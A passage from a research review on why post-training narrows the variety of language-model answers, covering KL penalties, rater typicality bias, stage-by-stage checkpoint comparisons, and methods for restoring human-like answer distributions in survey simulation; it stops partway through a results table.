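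Another dispute is about the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward version, which penalises a model for leaving out answers that the target includes. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse version, which averages over the model's own answers and so does little to discourage omissions. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) argues that the reverse direction causes a loss of diversity even when the target is diverse.

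GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from models too simple to represent several peaks. A language model can match a target with many peaks under either direction of the penalty, and switching to a forward penalty often still produces a target with one peak. Their argument is convincing when training reaches its optimum, but the direction could still matter if training stops earlier.

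Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "collapse". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. This is compatible with the other results, because that probability can still be very small. If an answer has a probability of 0.0001%, a survey researcher who asks the model the same question 100 times will almost certainly not see it.

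Amplifying the majority can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree in 37% of cases in one widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If three raters recognise a correct answer and a fourth misreads the question, a model that follows the majority is better than one that reproduces the split. This argument applies to questions of fact but not to the barking dog example, where the minority may have good reasons.

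### Familiarity as a tie-breaker

These accounts do not easily explain why answers to "Name a tree" concentrate. Raters have little reason to prefer "oak" to "maple", and if both earn equal rewards, preference optimisation would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters have a "typicality bias", which gives familiar answers slightly higher rewards than equally good unfamiliar ones. The proposal draws on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have encountered before and to trust text that is easy to process.

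*Verbalized Sampling* uses the base model's log probability as a measure of familiarity:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p₀(y),

plus a term that is the same for every answer and has no effect. Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the solution for preference optimisation gives

π*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ exp(β r_true(y)), with γ = 1 + αβ.

Among equally good answers, relative probabilities depend only on p₀(y)^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ.

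Suppose the base model answers "oak" 50% of the time, "maple" 30% and "pine" 20%, and all three are equally good. With γ = 2, "oak" rises to 66%. With α = 0.57 and β = 10, γ is 6.7 and the shares become 97%, 3% and 0.2%. Among equally good answers, typicality bias favours the one the base model already gave most often. It would also make assistants from different developers give the same answer if their base models, trained on much the same web text, have the same most common answer.

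The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness. The researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability got the higher helpfulness rating more often than chance. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Moving from a fairly improbable answer to a fairly probable one (two standard deviations apart) raised the chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

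This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they favour it because it is familiar. One of two equally correct answers may be clearer or better organised, and a base model may well give that answer a higher probability. In a second check, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. This check is even less able to separate familiarity from quality, because the paired answers did not have matching quality ratings. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 supplied the preferences.

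The estimate also doesn't fit the formula exactly, because it uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. The two are identical for a one-token answer. For answers that are all 100 tokens long, the measured bias would give γ = 1 + 10 × 0.57/100 = 1.06, which hardly sharpens the distribution. Typicality bias is therefore most plausible as an explanation for short answers. However, the 0.57 was measured on ordinary chatbot replies from HelpSteer, so applying it to one-word answers is an extrapolation.

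The account predicts that when answers are equally good, the assistant's most likely answer will also be its base model's most likely answer. The census of one-word answers doesn't test this, because it compared the answers with overall word frequencies. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but a base model could assign a higher probability to "carrot" as a reply to "Name a vegetable".

This sharpening could also explain why models exaggerate differences between groups. If a base model correctly gives Democrats a 60% chance of saying yes and Republicans a 40% chance, an exponent of 5 turns these into 88% and 12%. Party then explains 59% of the variation in answers instead of 4%. The calculation is the same whether the exponent comes from typicality bias, amplified rater preferences or a low temperature, so we can't tell from exaggerated group differences which one is responsible.

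### Errors from limited training data

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to maximise, so it needs a separate analysis. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If answers split 55/45 between two options, this probability is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505.

Suppose the true split is 55/45, which gives a match probability of 0.505, and two training runs on small samples learn splits of 65/35 and 45/55. The learned splits are right on average, but their match probabilities are 0.545 and 0.505, with a mean of 0.525. Random estimation error therefore makes models' answers slightly too alike on average. Systematic error can work in either direction. For example, if every run learned a 50/50 split, the match probability would be 0.5 and the answers would be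 slightly too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues write the expected match probability of a trained model as

match probability in the target + variance between runs + squared bias + alignment.

The variance and squared bias are never negative, but the alignment term is negative when a model systematically gives too little probability to answers that are common in the target. When 100 small models were fitted at each of 100 sample sizes to two artificial languages with known probabilities, the results included both too little and too much variety.

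They also proved that the difference in match probability between target and model can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between them. A model that learns a target distribution closely must therefore reproduce its variety, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't inevitably make answers uniform. But the target is whatever distribution the training examples come from, and if those examples mostly recommend talking to the neighbour, a model that learns them perfectly will do the same.

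More comparisons would reduce these errors, but even unlimited comparisons would not remove typicality bias or the amplification of majorities, because those follow from the raters' tastes and the training objective.

### Implications for decisiveness and abstraction

The preference optimisation account bears most directly on decisiveness. Even when raters are nearly indifferent between two options, the trained model may choose the same one almost every time. Slocum and colleagues extend this to factual multiple-choice questions, where they expect such models to be highly confident whether they are right or wrong.

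The mathematics predicts that a model will answer consistently, but its consistent answer can be "it depends." If 60% of raters prefer a balanced reply to a clear recommendation, a model that starts out evenly split between the two will give the balanced reply 98% of the time at β = 10. Whether a model commits or abstains depends on what raters rewarded in similar situations. This fits the mixed results on decisiveness, including the models that chose to decide randomly in every trial of a kidney dilemma. None of the accounts predicts that models will generally abstain less than people.

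Missing information explains even less about decisiveness. A best guess hides how divided a group is and how unsure each member is, but it does this for any group.

None of the accounts directly predicts abstraction, because their formulas don't include how general an answer is. Typicality bias could produce it if we also assume that general remarks take a few stock forms while personal experiences are all different. Suppose a base model explains its advice with "Open communication resolves conflicts" 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of 60 anecdotes, each with a probability of 1%. Squaring shrinks small probabilities by a larger factor, so with γ = 2 the stock phrase rises to 96% and the anecdotes' combined share falls from 60% to 4%.

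This argument is speculative, and it is weaker for long answers, which rarely repeat word for word. Sharpening can also favour a particular detail. When Slocum and colleagues had a DPO-trained model write many two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, it often gave the doctor the same name.

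## Experiments on training stages

In the mathematical accounts, the loss of variety comes mostly from preference optimisation, but these accounts assume that training reaches its optimum. Researchers study what happens in practice by comparing checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training) or by training models themselves. In most of the open models tested so far, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed more variety than the later stages did.

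### Base models and assistants

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, compared the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each version answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1, and Liu grouped similarly worded answers into clusters. The base model's ten answers formed 9.26 clusters on average, and the assistant's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the assistant.

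These are factual questions, so some of the lost variety is an improvement. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the assistant replied every time that they pass harmlessly through the body. A model that sometimes repeated a myth instead would score higher on variety.

Liu measured the large drop from 9.26 to 3.58 clusters on very short answers, cut off at 40 tokens, and the gap depends on this length. On a subset of 50 questions, the assistant's answers formed 3.02 clusters at 40 tokens but 8.30 at 200. Liu attributes part of this increase to the similarity measure, which finds less overlap between longer texts.

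*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) used questions without correct answers and compared the models with people. In one task, participants chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and later chose again. The score compares how much one person's two choices differ with how much different people's choices differ. It would be close to zero if everyone had the same associations, because one person's two choices would then differ as much as the choices of two people. This design separates disagreement between people from hesitation within a person, which few of the other studies do.

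People scored 15.82, and none of the models came close, even with 150 different personas. In a second task, participants judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of the same thing. This probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians among people. Most models scored lower, and they generally showed no more variety for politicians than for animals.

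The study compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, in which one model of each pair had received further preference training. That training lowered the colour score by about 0.5 and the probability of multiple concepts by about 0.08, though one pair, based on Google's Gemma, did not follow the pattern in some settings. The drop in the colour score is small compared with the human score of 15.82, so most of the gap between models and humans in that task probably existed before the last round of preference training. The study can't show how much of the gap came from SFT, because the only true base model, Llama 2 7B, gave too many invalid answers to include.

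### Which stage removes the variety

Parikh gave the prompts from the one-word census to checkpoints of three open models, with 20 answers per prompt. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the entropy of the answers fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35 during SFT and then to 1.09 during the two later stages, so SFT accounted for 88% of the total drop.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through several versions of post-training. It measured the average distance between the embeddings of 16 answers to the same prompt, across 15 tasks that included summaries, mathematics, stories and conversations about contested values. Liu, who blames direct preference optimisation (DPO), also compared checkpoints of two small models, Zephyr and Tülu 3.

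| Study | Model | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh | OLMo 3.1 32B | Entropy (bits) | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Parikh | OLMo 3 7B | Entropy (bits) | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Parikh | Tülu 3 8B | Entropy (bits) | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B Think | Embedding distance (% of base) | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
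| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Embedding distance (% of base) | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Liu | Zephyr 7B | Clusters in ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | Not used |
| Liu | Tülu 3 8B | Clusters in ten answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | Not tested | 9.31 |

Liu's figures hardly support blaming DPO alone for the loss of variety. In Zephyr, SFT removed 0.65 clusters and DPO 0.62. DPO had a larger effect only on the number of questions, out of 200, for which all ten answers fell into one cluster. That number rose from zero to three during SFT and from three to eight during DPO. In Tülu 3, variety fell slightly during SFT and mostly recovered afterwards. Parikh's figures for Tülu 3 also show no further loss after SFT.

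Differences in how the studies measure variety explain some of their disagreement. A base model asked to name a tree may continue the text without naming one, so part of the drop in Parikh's figures comes from the model learning to answer the question. Liu's measure can instead understate the loss of variety. Passages of 40 tokens are seldom worded alike, so even an assistant that has lost a good deal of variety can score close to the maximum of ten clusters.

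A stage's effect also depends on its training data and on how much variety earlier stages have removed. The Think version of OLMo 3 lost 62% of its variety during SFT on 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by just two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think model after SFT and went through a second round of SFT on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, which raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. DPO then removed 23 points from the Instruct version but only 4 from Think, which had less variety left to lose.

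Later training can also increase variety in commercial models. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same base model, but V3.2 went through further training and a new form of reinforcement learning. In the census, V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, and V3.2 did so in 7.

Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model preserved 93% of its variety on average. This fits the rule that training leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged, though the training may also have changed the model little on some tasks. Stories from these models were about as good as the base model's. The Think and Instruct versions wrote better stories in over 97% of comparisons but lost 63% of the variety.

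Training also reduces variety by removing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on simple programming tasks. This explanation is less relevant to conversations about contested values, where the Think version lost 78% of its variety. Its answers there had similar embeddings but often contradicted one another, and the researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different opinions or incoherence.

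SFT uses no raters or reward, so neither the amplification of majorities nor typicality bias can affect it directly. They could still affect it indirectly, because developers often take SFT examples from other assistants. The Instruct data included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. A new model could therefore learn uniform answers from an older one before its own preference training begins, but none of these studies tested this.

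### Sharpening what the base model already favours

SFT could teach a model new favourite answers or strengthen ones it already has. To find out which, Parikh took about six of the most common census answers in each category and calculated the probability each base model gave to each one. The base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

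For OLMo 3.1 32B, this figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the favourite's share of the candidates' combined probability rose from 44% to 58%. SFT therefore mostly strengthened an existing preference. The word "serendipity" was an exception. When asked to pick a word, the base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

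Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, examined the same question by controlling the SFT data. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The trained model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. For every topic except hope, it used one image clearly more often than any other, although the SFT data contained none of these images.

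Next, they added a single metaphor per topic to the training data and checked how often the model used its image.

| Image in the added example | Share of the model's metaphors that used it |
|---|---|
| The model's favourite image | 48% to 92% |
| Its sixth most common image | 1% to 12% |
| An implausible food image, such as "Time is a sandwich" | The model did not learn it |

After training on the sandwich example, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors. In Fortier and colleagues' next experiment, it did learn the implausible metaphor for time when the data contained five to seven copies of it. A common phrase could easily appear that often in a dataset with millions of examples. Their conclusion that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one is therefore too strong. The results better support the weaker claim that a model needs much less training to adopt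 an answer it already favours.

Fortier and colleagues also found that base models converge on preferred metaphors under some prompts, before any post-training. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar sequence in tasks that ask for a random answer. During SFT, answers collapse onto a distribution already present in the base model, and DPO then concentrates them further. For random colour names, the researchers could not identify the base model's distribution, so they showed only the later concentration. A distribution from one model family could predict where another family's answers would settle, which may help explain why models from different companies give the same answers.

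### Training a model to take one side

Published checkpoints differ in many ways at once, so Dierking and colleagues trained models on a single, deliberately one-sided signal. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism.

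For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model to prefer one side and another copy to prefer the opposite side. They tested the copies on questions left out of the training, including all those about work and family. The main experiment used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, and measured three things:

- **Default:** how often the model favours the trained side when the prompt doesn't mention either.
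- **Steerability:** how often it gives the requested answer when told to take one side and, separately, the other.
- **Recognition:** how often it can identify which answer expresses each side.

A question counted towards steerability or recognition only if the model succeeded for both sides. These are the averages for Llama 3.1.

| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
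|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The models favoured the trained side by default on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of their first pass through the data. Steerability took longer to disappear, falling to 27% after 48 training steps and below 1% after 1,314. By then, the model chose the trained side almost every time, even when told to take the other.

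Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. This suggests that steering usually failed because the model could not tell which answer the instruction called for, not because it refused to give it. To test this, Dierking and colleagues gave the trained models further SFT on recognition questions alone, which restored steerability and mostly preserved the trained default. But the recognition and steering prompts were worded similarly, so the models may just have relearned to attend to that kind of instruction.

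The models also did much better when they answered in their own words. A judge model rated how well these answers followed an instruction to take the untrained side, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the answers still leaned towards the requested side. The models could no longer choose the untrained side's answer from two options, but they could still argue for that side. One-sided training on multiple-choice questions may have taught them to ignore instructions in that format.

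The default did carry over to free text, though the models had trained only on multiple-choice questions. Without instructions, their answers moved from neutral to 6.09 in favour of the trained side.

Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to test how training amplifies majorities. They simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions. As before, a higher β means stronger reward pressure.

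| Preference for the trained side in the data | Default at β = 5 | Default at β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

Under strong reward pressure, a 75% majority had the same effect as unanimity, largely because the reward model already scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question, including most of those where the label favoured the other side. With a 55% majority, the reward models scored the majority's side higher on only about two-thirds of the test questions, close to the final default of 70%.

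These defaults are the percentage of questions on which the trained side is more probable. A model with a 70% default could answer each question the same way every time, taking the trained side on 70% of questions, rather than splitting its answers 70/30 on each one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training spreads one perspective across topics than of how much a model's answers to the same question vary.

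The effect was weaker with survey questions. On 719 political questions from Pew polls, Llama 3.1 started with 46% steerability and 13% recognition, so both had less room to fall. One-sided SFT reduced steerability to 31%, but recognition rose to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%.

Each configuration was trained only once. The main scores depend on the probabilities of answer letters, which had become very small in some trained models, but steerability was also below 1% in the six Llama models that still put most of their probability on the letters. The main limitation is that in ordinary post-training, developers combine many goals and do not deliberately reward one side of every dilemma. If ordinary post-training has a milder version of this effect, it could make persona prompts less effective, since they also ask a model to answer from a perspective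 other than its default.

### Reasoning and sampling settings

Some of the difference between a base model and an assistant in everyday use comes from how the assistant is run, including whether it reasons before answering. Parikh tested 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, and 22 of them gave more conventional one-word answers with reasoning on. The average surprisal was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without, so a typical answer was about 1.5 times as common among other models' answers when the model reasoned first.

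Karouzos and colleagues found that suppressing reasoning in the Think version of OLMo 3 had almost no effect on the variety of its answers. The largest increase they mention was in stories, where the average embedding distance rose from about 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.54 for the base model. They conclude that training had already narrowed the model's answers.

These results are compatible because a model's answers can become more conventional without becoming more repetitive. If a model answers "gouda" eight times without reasoning and "cheddar" eight times with reasoning, reasoning has made its answers more conventional but no less varied. The Think version had also learned to reason before every answer, so suppressing its reasoning put it in an unfamiliar situation, whereas the models in the census could answer with or without reasoning.

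Temperature had a limited effect on Qwen3-14B. When Liu raised it from 0.3 to 1.5 on 50 factual questions, the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster fell from 62% to 38%.

### Rater preferences and impersonal text

For abstraction, no comparable series of checkpoints shows when general statements replace particular people and events. The most relevant evidence is about what raters prefer. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measures how human-like a text sounds by using the language model GPT-2 to compare the text's probability after "He said" or "She said" with its probability after "It said". On this measure, "I love you!" sounds more human-like than a line of code.

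In each of five preference datasets, the responses that people or automated raters preferred were less human-like on average than the rejected ones. The difference was largest in PRISM, which has many conversations about values, but even there it was only about 4%. For greetings, however, the replies people preferred were slightly more human-like than the ones they rejected.

Some evidence suggests that training on these preferences changes how a model writes. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train an assistant version of Llama 3 on 500 ordinary preference pairs, chosen without regard to tone, and its answers became less human-like. They also trained another copy on pairs in which the preferred response was the less human-like one. Judges preferred this copy's answers in 40% of cases and the original model's in 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

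Post-training as a whole may have the opposite effect, since assistants' answers were more human-like than ordinary web text, though less than people's answers to the same prompts. The comparison with web text is rough because much of it isn't conversation. Post-training can therefore make assistants sound friendlier even though it also makes their sentences more noun-heavy, as the comparison of writing styles showed for Llama models.

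Answers with a less human-like tone can be more concrete or more abstract, as two preference pairs from Cheng and colleagues illustrate. One user asked how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected answer began with a cheerful offer of help, while the preferred one was less human-like but more concrete, naming a specific programming tool. Another user asked about legalising cannabis. The rejected answer mentioned Colorado and a feeling of nostalgia, while the preferred one opened more abstractly, with the general remark that the subject is much debated.

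Only the second pair fits the idea that raters reward abstraction. Some judges also disliked a model claiming feelings it can't have. Raters might penalise invented personal experiences for the same reason, which would remove one common source of concrete detail from a model's opinions. To test this, researchers would need to have raters choose between equally good answers that differ only in whether they mention a particular event, then train a model on those choices.

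## Attempts to restore the human spread

Researchers have tried to restore the missing variety with new prompts, training on survey results and changes to preference training. Each attempt also tests an explanation of why the variety is missing. For example, if post-training had only sharpened a roughly correct distribution, raising the temperature should be enough to repair it.

A simulated sample can match the human spread of answers and still be unrealistic. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* included a sampler that used no language model and drew each simulated American's answers at random from those of the person's party, so each party's share of each answer was right by design. But its answers on unrelated topics were only half as strongly correlated as people's, and its simulated people were 13% as consistent as real ones when asked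 again. A good simulated sample also needs the right people giving each answer and the right correlations between answers.

### Noise and stable differences

In the same study, ordinary personas erred in the opposite direction from the sampler, with opinions on unrelated issues correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly as people's. The usual remedies are raising the temperature, telling the model that people often hold mixed views, and giving each persona a longer life story. All three weakened the correlations in Qwen3.8 27B, but mainly by making each persona answer more randomly.

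Random answering lowers a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2),

where reliability is the correlation between two rounds of answers to the same question. If two opinions have an underlying correlation of 0.6 and each question has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.3. A simulated sample can therefore reach a realistic correlation for the wrong reason.

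The researchers could detect this because most of the 622 people in one survey answered the same questions again ten days later. People switched sides on 8.1% of questions, while Qwen's personas with the usual remedies switched on roughly 15% to 18%. This table shows results for that survey after the researchers adjusted all the simulated answers to match each party's shares.

| Who answers | Error in correlations | Consistency when asked again (people = 1) | Correlation between unrelated topics (people = 1) |
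|---|---|---|---|
| A second sample of people | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Random draws by party | 1.97 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary personas | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| With a higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| With the mixed-views instruction | 1.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| With that instruction, made consistent | 2.24 | 0.93 | 1.59 |
| Latent-predisposition personas | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

The higher temperature would look better judged by the first column alone, but it made the personas only about a third as consistent as people. When the researchers sharpened the answers of personas given the mixed-views instruction, making them nearly as consistent as people's answers, the excess correlations came back.

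The paper proposes latent-predisposition personas, which add stable differences instead. Each persona gets a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and departures from its party's usual views, which are more frequent in personas that rarely follow politics. One is a strong Democrat who is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate policy and noticeably more liberal on bank regulation. The researchers then sharpen the model's probabilities, so that a persona gives much the same answer each time, and adjust the results to match published shares.

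When the researchers compared methods at 90% of human consistency, this method had the smallest correlation error in all six combinations of three surveys and two open models. Replacing the predispositions with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error to 2.10, so prompt length doesn't explain the improvement. The result supports the view that ordinary personas leave out stable differences between people.

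The errors were still larger than those between two samples of people. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the mixed-views instruction did better once the answers matched each party's shares. The personas also overreacted to news stories, which moved people's opinions by 0.10 standard deviations on average but those of Qwen's new personas by 0.39 to 0.48.

The method also assigns the departures at random, so a simulated Democrat may be conservative on climate policy when the real person with the same profile is not. The links improve, but the model does not get better at predicting who holds which view.

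Real information about people should help restore the human spread. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, built personas of Europeans over 50 from about 175 of each person's survey answers and compared them with personas based on seven demographic traits. The richer personas' answers were closer to the human distributions and less concentrated around the average. Only the richer personas reproduced an earlier American finding about how attitudes to risk, attitudes to the future and financial knowledge combine to predict retirement savings.

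Even so, they gave too few extreme answers, and too few wrong or "don't know" answers to financial knowledge questions. In the item-mean study, more detail also improved predictions of individuals only slightly, so longer personas are at best a partial remedy.

### Asking for a distribution

Another approach is to ask a model how a group would answer instead of asking it to answer as a member of that group. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared four ways of getting a distribution of answers for a group such as Democrats. It used political and cultural surveys, plus new data from 346 people on which books they would read. The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers.

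| Model | States the shares | Writes 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities | Token probabilities after temperature adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

Splitting the answers evenly between the options, without using a model, gives a distance of 0.363, which is better than any of the unadjusted token probabilities. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error, as the sharpening explanation predicts. It barely helped Llama 3, so Llama's probabilities must have been wrong in other ways too. Having the models state the share of answers each option would get worked best for all three.

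These models are old, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same advantage for most general-purpose models. Models built to imitate human behaviour tended to show the reverse. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when researchers sampled its answers and last when it stated a distribution.

A researcher can draw answers at random in proportion to the stated shares to get a sample with the desired spread. But drawing separately for each question loses the links between answers to different questions, as the party sampler did.

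Getting the model to make the draws itself is harder. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tried prompts that included a step-by-step procedure in which the model lists the cumulative probabilities, draws a number between 0 and 1, and returns the option whose range contains it. The model still has to produce a random number.

In an extreme example from *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small older model, gave heads a probability of 67.8% when told to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. Larger models were no better at sampling from stated distributions in general, and the best remedy that required no training removed only 19% of the error.

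Arabi and colleagues therefore trained the model with a reward that depends on how often it gives each answer. Their method generates a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one the reward

2 × (target share of the answer − its share among the other answers in the group).

Suppose the target for the barking-dog question is 55% "talk", 30% "complain" and 15% "not sure", and a group of 64 answers contains 59 "talk", 4 "complain" and 1 "not sure". Each "talk" answer gets a reward of −0.74, each "complain" answer 0.50, and the "not sure" answer 0.30. Training then makes the rarer answers more likely until the shares approach the target.

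After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the probability of heads for the biased coin fell to 4.1%. Draws from stated opinion distributions also improved. For kinds of distribution absent from training, the median total variation distance was still 0.38 above a perfect sampler's. The method needs a target distribution, so it can teach a model how to sample from one but not what people think.

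### Asking for several answers

Open-ended questions rarely come with a list of options to assign percentages to. *Verbalized Sampling*, which attributes concentrated answers to raters' preference for familiar text, proposes asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. Zhang, Yu and colleagues reasoned that asking for one joke produces the most typical one, while asking for a distribution produces something closer to the base model's range.

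The test used poems written by Tülu 3 70B at successive stages of training. The diversity score is the average embedding distance between poems, as a percentage. It was 45.4% for the base model. With a direct request, it fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, but with the new prompt it stayed at about 30%. A different prompt can therefore still recover much of the variety that seems to disappear in training.

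Asking for several answers may matter more than the probabilities. For each task, 30 people rated how different the two texts in each pair were, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Task | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for probabilities did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers with a plain request and 87.2% when asked for probabilities.

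Neither result shows that the variety is human-like. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared models with people on one task, using recorded conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to a children's charity. When models played the potential donor, the new prompt brought their donations closer to the distribution of human donations. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model trained on the human conversations. Models using the prompt still wrote more complex sentences than people did.

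For questions such as "Name a US state", the model's answers were compared with how often each state appears in a collection of web text. A closer match is good evidence that the prompt recovers patterns from training text. But people may think of the state they live in, which would give a different distribution from the web text.

### Fine-tuning on survey results

If models lack variety because of what developers trained them on, training them on the distribution of human answers should help. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected the answers of 22 groups of Americans to 3,229 Pew questions. They trained four base models to give each answer letter a probability equal to the share of the group that chose it, then tested the models on questions left out of training.

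For Llama 3 70B, the Wasserstein distance from people's answers fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after fine-tuning. For comparison, an even split between the options would be 0.178 from people's answers, and two samples of the same people are 0.031 apart. Suh and colleagues report a reduction of 32% to 46% across the four models, but their published average distances imply at most 40% on this test. The gains were similar for groups absent from the training data and for questions from another organisation's survey.

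After the training, the models' answers also reflected some differences between groups. College graduates answer more like people with some college education than like people who never finished high school. The fine-tuned Llama 2 7B reproduced this pattern across six levels of education after training on only two, while the original model did not reproduce it.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, did something similar with country results from the World Values Survey. As a control, they also tested prompts that named a randomly chosen wrong country. The table gives 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher values mean the model's distribution of answers is closer to the human one.

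| Llama 3 8B | Before training | After training, wrong country named | After training, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 |
| Assistant | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

The assistant started far behind its base model at matching the spread of human answers, but ended slightly ahead after training on survey results. Such training could reverse whatever post-training had done to the assistant's answer distributions.

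However, most of the assistant's gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country. Across the seven models tested, 47% to 90% of the improvement remained. Some of it should, because people in different countries often give similar answers, but a model can also gain a lot just by learning how survey answers usually spread over the options. The trained models' predictions still varied less between countries than the real answers did.

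The assistant scored about 0.88 on training questions in countries it had not seen, but only about 0.78 on new questions. A researcher hoping to avoid a survey needs it to predict answers to new questions.

Both studies trained models on one question at a time, which gives a model no direct information about how a person's answers to different questions are related. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, earlier work on the World Values Survey found that neither personas nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between answers.

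### Learning when people hesitate

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can also restore indecision. They used kidney-allocation choices from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients, some with the option of flipping a coin. They fine-tuned four open models on 30 choices per person and had them predict the other ten.

| Model | Correct without the coin option, before → after | Correct with the coin option, before → after |
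|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% → 69% | 41% → 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 74% | 46% → 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58% → 77% | 45% → 66% |
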